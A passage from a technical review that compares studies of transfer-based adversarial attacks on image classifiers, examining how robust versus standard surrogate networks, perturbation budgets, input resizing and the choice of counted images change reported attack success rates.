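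LGV is an exception that still supports the general pattern, because its extra training of the surrogate uses no attacked images and erased the surrogate's robustness. Djilani and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten networks that LGV had derived from the robust surrogate, and all of them fell to 0% accuracy. Ten networks that Ghost had derived from the same surrogate kept 51.5% on average. The LGV attack behaved as if it came from a standard surrogate, fooling the standard ResNet-50 on 81% of images and Swin-L on fewer than 2%.

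### Sensitivity maps and normalised success

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities* that training for robustness leaves networks with similar remaining weaknesses. They tested plain PGD, which has no features meant to improve transfer, on 500 images that every network in the comparison labelled correctly. Their results show that sharing an architecture doesn't guarantee transfer. At 4/255, PGD computed on a standard ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 on two of the 500 images (0.4%), while PGD computed on the robust network fooled the standard one on 5.6%.

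To compare networks directly, they drew what they call adversarial sensitivity maps. For each colour value of each pixel, the map holds +1 if the gradient of the loss is above a small threshold, −1 if it is below minus that threshold, and 0 if it lies between. The map thus records where a small change matters and in which direction, but not how much. The similarity of two maps is the cosine between them, which for entries of this kind works out as

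similarity = (a − d) / √(n₁ · n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of non-zero entries in the two maps, a is the number of places where both are non-zero with the same sign, and d is the number where both are non-zero with different signs. If one map has 100 non-zero entries, the other has 400, and they overlap in 80 places with matching signs in 60, the similarity is (60 − 20)/√(100 × 400), or 0.2. Two unrelated maps would have about as many matching signs as differing ones, so their similarity would be close to zero.

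Averaged over 100 images, the similarity was positive for every pair of robust networks and near zero for every pair that included a standard network. This agrees with the gradient comparison in *RobustBlack*, which used no threshold. One weakness of the maps is that they use the same threshold for all networks. Robust networks have much smaller gradients, so their maps contain more zeros and the comparison depends on fewer, stronger entries.

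Because a target's white-box robustness caps the success of any transfer attack, Wang, Zheng and colleagues also divide by the white-box rate:

normalised success = transfer success on the target / white-box success on the same target

A value of 100% would mean that the transfer attack does as well as the same attack with full access. The next table gives PGD success rates between four robust networks at 4/255, in per cent, with the normalised rate, calculated from these figures, in brackets:

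| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2, white-box | 1.4 (10) | 8.4 (20) | 3.6 (11) |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 (21) | 14.2, white-box | 7.4 (18) | 5.0 (15) |
| ViT-B | 7.4 (23) | 1.6 (11) | 42.0, white-box | 5.4 (17) |
| Swin-B | 7.0 (22) | 2.2 (15) | 13.6 (32) | 32.4, white-box |

The transfer rates average 5.8%, and the normalised rates average 18%. The normalised rate from the standard ResNet-50 to the robust one is about 1%. Attacks therefore transfer far better between robust networks, even those with quite different architectures, than from a standard network to its own robust version. The highest rate is from Swin-B to ViT-B, two transformers that the same team trained.

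The normalised rate is informative only when the white-box attack in its denominator is strong. With full access to the robust ResNet-50, an attack called P2FA fooled it on only 2.0% of images. When P2FA crafted the images on the standard ResNet-50 instead, it fooled the robust model on 0.6% of them, or three images, yet the normalised rate was 30%.

Whether robust networks are more alike than standard ones also depends on the attack. With PGD, robust networks fooled one another on 5.8% of images, while a standard ResNet-50 fooled three other standard networks on 2.8%. With OPS, which varies the input to improve transfer, the rates were 5.9% for the robust networks and 14.3% for the standard ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take the similar PGD and OPS rates on robust networks as a sign that shared weaknesses, rather than attack design, produce the transfer. But OPS had white-box success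 rates of only 4% to 17% on the robust surrogates, so it may have optimised badly. At 16/255, OPS transferred better than PGD between robust networks, with a rate of 48.5% compared with 37.2%.

The paper's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, fits its results on purifiers better than its results on adversarially trained classifiers. Purifiers clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. An attack computed through one purifier succeeded on an average of 80.4% of images at 4/255 across eight other purifiers and the bare classifier. All of these systems used the same standard ResNet-50 as the classifier, which makes transfer easier. The average among adversarially trained classifiers was 5.8%, which indicates a shared weakness but is too low to call a breach.

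Shared starting weights can make the overlap much larger. The same team tested three robust versions of CLIP's image encoder inside a system that answers questions about pictures. Attacks computed on one version, FARE, succeeded on 11.6% of images against another, SimCLIP. White-box attacks on SimCLIP succeeded on only 12.8%.

### Do robust surrogates help against standard targets?

The 35-point loss on the standard ResNet-50 seems to contradict two other studies. The earlier one, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), used ResNet-50 surrogates from the set trained by Salman and colleagues, with L2 training radii from 0 to 5. It ran a 300-step targeted attack at 16/255, with momentum, blur and random resizing, on 1,000 images, each from a different class and each with its own target class.

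They also varied the loss, using either cross-entropy, the usual training loss, or the logit loss, which simply raises the raw score of the desired label. The table gives success rates in per cent. The first column of results is an average calculated from the paper's figures for eight standard convolutional networks.

| Surrogate's L2 radius | Loss | Convolutional targets | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
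| None (standard) | Logit | 43.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | Logit | 72.6 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | Logit | 57.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| None (standard) | Cross-entropy | 12.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | Cross-entropy | 53.5 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 61.2 | 29.9 | 19.9 |

With the logit loss, success on convolutional targets peaked at a radius of 0.1 and fell steadily at larger radii. The best radius depended on both the target and the loss. It was larger for transformer targets, and with cross-entropy a radius of 1 beat 0.1 on convolutional targets too. Against adversarially trained targets, success kept rising as the surrogate became more robust.

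Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to features that networks share. A lightly robust network uses many of the same features as standard networks, but not the most fragile ones, which tend to be specific to one network. A very robust network uses so few of these features that attacks on it miss some that standard targets rely on.

To test this, they altered an image until its representation in the surrogate's last internal layer matched that of a different image, and then measured how similar the two images' representations were in the same layer of another network. Averaged over the eight convolutional targets, the cosine similarity was 0.40 with the standard surrogate, and 0.54, 0.41 and 0.37 with surrogates robustly trained at radii of 0.1, 3 and 5. By this measure, the advantage is gone at a radius of 3. Training at that radius lowers a ResNet-50's clean accuracy about as much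 as L∞ training at 4/255 does.

The later study is *Defense That Attacks*. Awad and colleagues attacked 16 large networks, half of them adversarially trained, from four small architectures in standard and robust versions. They trained the robust versions at 2/255 with a cheaper procedure that updates the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient computation. Their attack, at 16/255, replaces the ordinary gradient with an average over versions of the image from nearly black to full brightness. They report accuracy on the attacked images, with existing errors included. Dividing by the targets' average clean accuracy gives the share of correct answers lost, in per cent:

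| Surrogates | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58 | 25 |
| Adversarially trained | 66 | 80 |

Attacks from robust surrogates were more effective on both kinds of target, but only slightly so on standard ones. Within a model family, the standard surrogate was more effective. DenseNet201 kept 8.5% accuracy under attacks from a standard DenseNet121 and 12.0% under attacks from the robust version, and the EfficientNet and ViT pairs show the same pattern. Awad and colleagues attribute the robust surrogates' general advantage to attention to whole objects. In their example, the robust DenseNet121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard one relied on feathers and background, but a few such pictures can't establish the explanation.

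### Training radius and attack budget

In *RobustBlack*, the attack budget equals the one its robust surrogate was presumably trained to withstand. In the other two studies, the attack is far larger than the training perturbations. If this difference matters, robust surrogates should do badly in other tests where the attack and training budgets match.

Jiang and Chen (2026) ran such a test in *The Scissors Effect*, launching the momentum attack from standard and robust surrogates on ImageNet at 16/255 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table lists their results with the others. The rates are in per cent and can be compared only within a row.

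| Standard targets | Training budget of robust surrogate | Attack budget | Success from standard surrogate | Success from robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight on ImageNet (Awad and colleagues) | 2/255 | 16/255 | 58 | 66 |
| Four on ImageNet (Jiang and Chen) | 4/255 | 16/255 | 44.0 | 76.0 |
| Two on CIFAR-10 (Jiang and Chen) | 8/255 | 8/255 | 83.9 | 29.1 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet (Djilani and colleagues) | 4/255 | 4/255 | 51.6 | 16.0 |

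The training budgets in the last three rows are probably right, but they are inferred from the usual values for public robust models on these datasets. Attacks from the robust surrogate transfer better when their perturbations are four or eight times as large as those used in training, and much worse when the two are equal.

*Shared Vulnerabilities* fits the same pattern. At 16/255, PGD computed on a robust Swin-B fooled four standard networks on an average of 78.5% of images, or 72.8% when the standard Swin-B is excluded. PGD computed on a standard ResNet-50 fooled the other networks on 6.2% of images. At 4/255, PGD computed on the robust ResNet-50 fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images, compared with 79.0% for the robust Swin-B at 16/255. This comparison changes both the surrogate and the budget, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, but the difference is too large to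 ignore.

A plausible explanation is that adversarial training leaves few perturbations within the training budget that fool the surrogate. An attack of that size makes only a faint, coarse change to the object, while a standard target is far more sensitive to fine detail. At four times the budget, the coarse change becomes strong enough to fool almost any network.

The training budget affects transfer separately from the attack budget. With the attack budget fixed at 16/255, Jiang and Chen got a success rate of 76.0% from one robust ResNet-50 and 82.1% from another trained at a budget of 2. They also report that transfer again peaked with lightly robust models when they tested a wider range of training budgets.

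Similar architectures may explain some of the remaining gap. The standard surrogate in *RobustBlack* was a WideResNet and the only standard target was a ResNet. Awad and colleagues also found that standard surrogates beat robust ones in pairings of this kind, but only by a few points. Springer and colleagues' slightly robust ResNet-50 did far better than the standard one, even against a second version of ResNet-50. The perturbation budget is probably the larger factor. This could be checked directly by running the same pair of surrogates against the same standard targets at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, but *RobustBlack* varies the budget only for standard surrogates.

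### Smaller budgets and targeted attacks

Wang, Zheng and colleagues see the 78.5% as a reason for caution about the usual test, an untargeted attack at 16/255. They argue that a perturbation this large can damage the picture enough to cause errors in many networks, even if those networks share no weakness. They propose a perturbation limit of 4/255 for the main test and targeted attacks at 16/255 as a second test. The table shows how much these conditions change the results for attacks computed on a standard ResNet-50. The first three columns of results are average success rates on standard ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, and the last is the targeted success rate on the surrogate itself, all in per cent.

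| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted on the surrogate, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 99.4 |
| MEF, which seeks flat regions of the loss | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 61.8 |
| AWT, which adjusts the surrogate's weights | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| BFA, which disturbs internal features | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 27.0 |
| OPS, which varies the input | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 100.0 |

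With the smaller budget, the four stronger attacks succeed only about a seventh to a fifth as often. OPS stays first, but the order of the other three is reversed. The targeted results are harder to interpret because AWT and BFA usually failed to produce the chosen label even on the surrogate, so their low transfer rates partly reflect unfinished optimisation. All the attacks ran for ten steps. Springer and colleagues used 300, and their standard ResNet-50 surrogate reached 43.2% on convolutional targets, so targeted transfer can succeed more often than it does in this table.

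Those targeted results also limit how much general damage to the image can explain. Damage may cause some error, but it won't make most images receive one label chosen in advance out of a thousand, so the 72.6% from the lightly robust surrogate must come mostly from features that the networks share. The evidence is less clear for strongly robust surrogates. Their untargeted success at 16/255 is high, but the similarity measured by Springer and colleagues had fallen back to the standard level by a radius of 3. Part of the 78.5% could well be due to general damage.

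The perturbation budget matters more for robust targets than for standard ones, because standard targets already fail often at 4/255. In *RobustBlack*, raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 multiplied the success rate of the momentum attack from a standard surrogate by about 1.5 on the standard ResNet-50 and by almost 7 on the robust one. TREMBA's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 rose from 3.6% to 9.5% at 8/255 and 32.7% at 16/255. Between the four robust networks of *Shared Vulnerabilities*, quadrupling the budget raised average PGD success from 5.8% to 37.2%, and the average normalised rate from 18% to 43%. An adversarially trained network that resists transfer at 4/255 can therefore fail often at 16/255 if the attacker has a robust surrogate.

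### Which networks and images a benchmark includes

Recent comparisons differ in all of these conditions at once:

| Study | Robust targets | Surrogates | L∞ budget | Images counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | One adversarially trained network, four defences that clean the image or add noise | Mainly a standard ResNet-50 | 16/255 | All |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubDef, one adversarially trained network | Standard and robust | 16/255 | Those that four standard networks label correctly |
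| Djilani and colleagues | Nine RobustBench models | Standard and robust | 4/255, with some tests at 8 and 16/255 | All, with any changed label a success |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Four RobustBench classifiers, eight purifiers, three image encoders | Standard and robust | 4/255, with some tests at 16/255 | Those that every system compared gets right |

The choice of surrogate can make an adversarially trained target look nearly immune to better attacks. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the plain ten-step attack succeeded 7.5% of the time on a standard ViT, and GRA, the strongest of the attacks that refine the gradient computation, succeeded 46.3% of the time. On the adversarially trained target, the rates were 39.7% and 49.7%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, stronger attacks from standard surrogates barely raised the adversarially trained target's error rate above the 22%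 it showed without any attack, whereas plain PGD on an L∞-trained surrogate raised it to 62%.

That 22% arises because only the four standard networks had to label the chosen images correctly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues avoid such a floor by using only images that every compared system, including the robust ones, labels correctly, but this favours easier images. White-box PGD made their robust ResNet-50 misclassify 32.2% of these images. On the RobustBench images, AutoAttack made Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 misclassify about 45% of those it had labelled correctly. AutoAttack is also stronger than PGD, so the choice of images explains only part of the gap.

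Counting all images also shrinks the measured difference between two attacks. If wrong answers stay wrong and the target's clean accuracy is A, then

difference over all images = A × difference over correctly labelled images

Jiang and Chen report one comparison both over all images and over only those that the target labelled correctly. Adding random resizing to the attack from a robust surrogate lowered success by 10.3 percentage points on the first measure and 12.1 points on the second. The ratio of the two drops, 0.85, is a plausible clean accuracy for their targets.

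### Attack settings that suit standard surrogates

Many transfer attacks randomly resize the image by default because this makes attacks built on standard surrogates transfer better. Jiang and Chen varied the probability of resizing at each step from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, the success rate of attacks from a standard ResNet-50 rose by 14.9 points, while the rates from two robust ResNet-50s fell by 9.9 and 7.5. On CIFAR-10, the robust surrogates lost 8.4 and 7.1 points. The standard surrogate gained 3.9 points at a probability of 0.4 but almost nothing at 1. On CIFAR-100, the effect nearly vanished.

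Jiang and Chen propose that resizing adds one kind of error to the gradient and reduces another. It shifts the gradient away from the one for the original image, which harms the attack, but averaging over many resized copies removes noise, which helps it. A standard network's gradient is noisy enough for the benefit to outweigh the harm, whereas a robust network's gradient is already smooth, so averaging helps little. They measured both the shift and the noise and found this difference in noise, but they present this only as a possible explanation, partly because the simplified model behind their mathematical argument fits real gradients poorly.

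They warn that leaving resizing on with a robust surrogate makes the tested target look safer than it is. Their main ImageNet results concern standard targets, but *RobustBlack* suggests that the effect is small for robust targets at 4/255. With the robust WideResNet as surrogate, adding resizing changed the momentum attack's success rate from 8.94% to 8.72% on Swin-L, from 9.67% to 9.74% on ConvNeXt-L and from 12.44% to 13.83% on ResNet-18. Djilani and colleagues applied resizing with a probability of one half, which may have reduced its effect. Adding the blur that had earlier defeated the ensemble-trained Inception networks reduced success more. With both blur and resizing, the robust surrogate fooled Swin-L on only 6.78% of images, whereas the same combination with a standard surrogate had been the most successful single-surrogate attack on that target.
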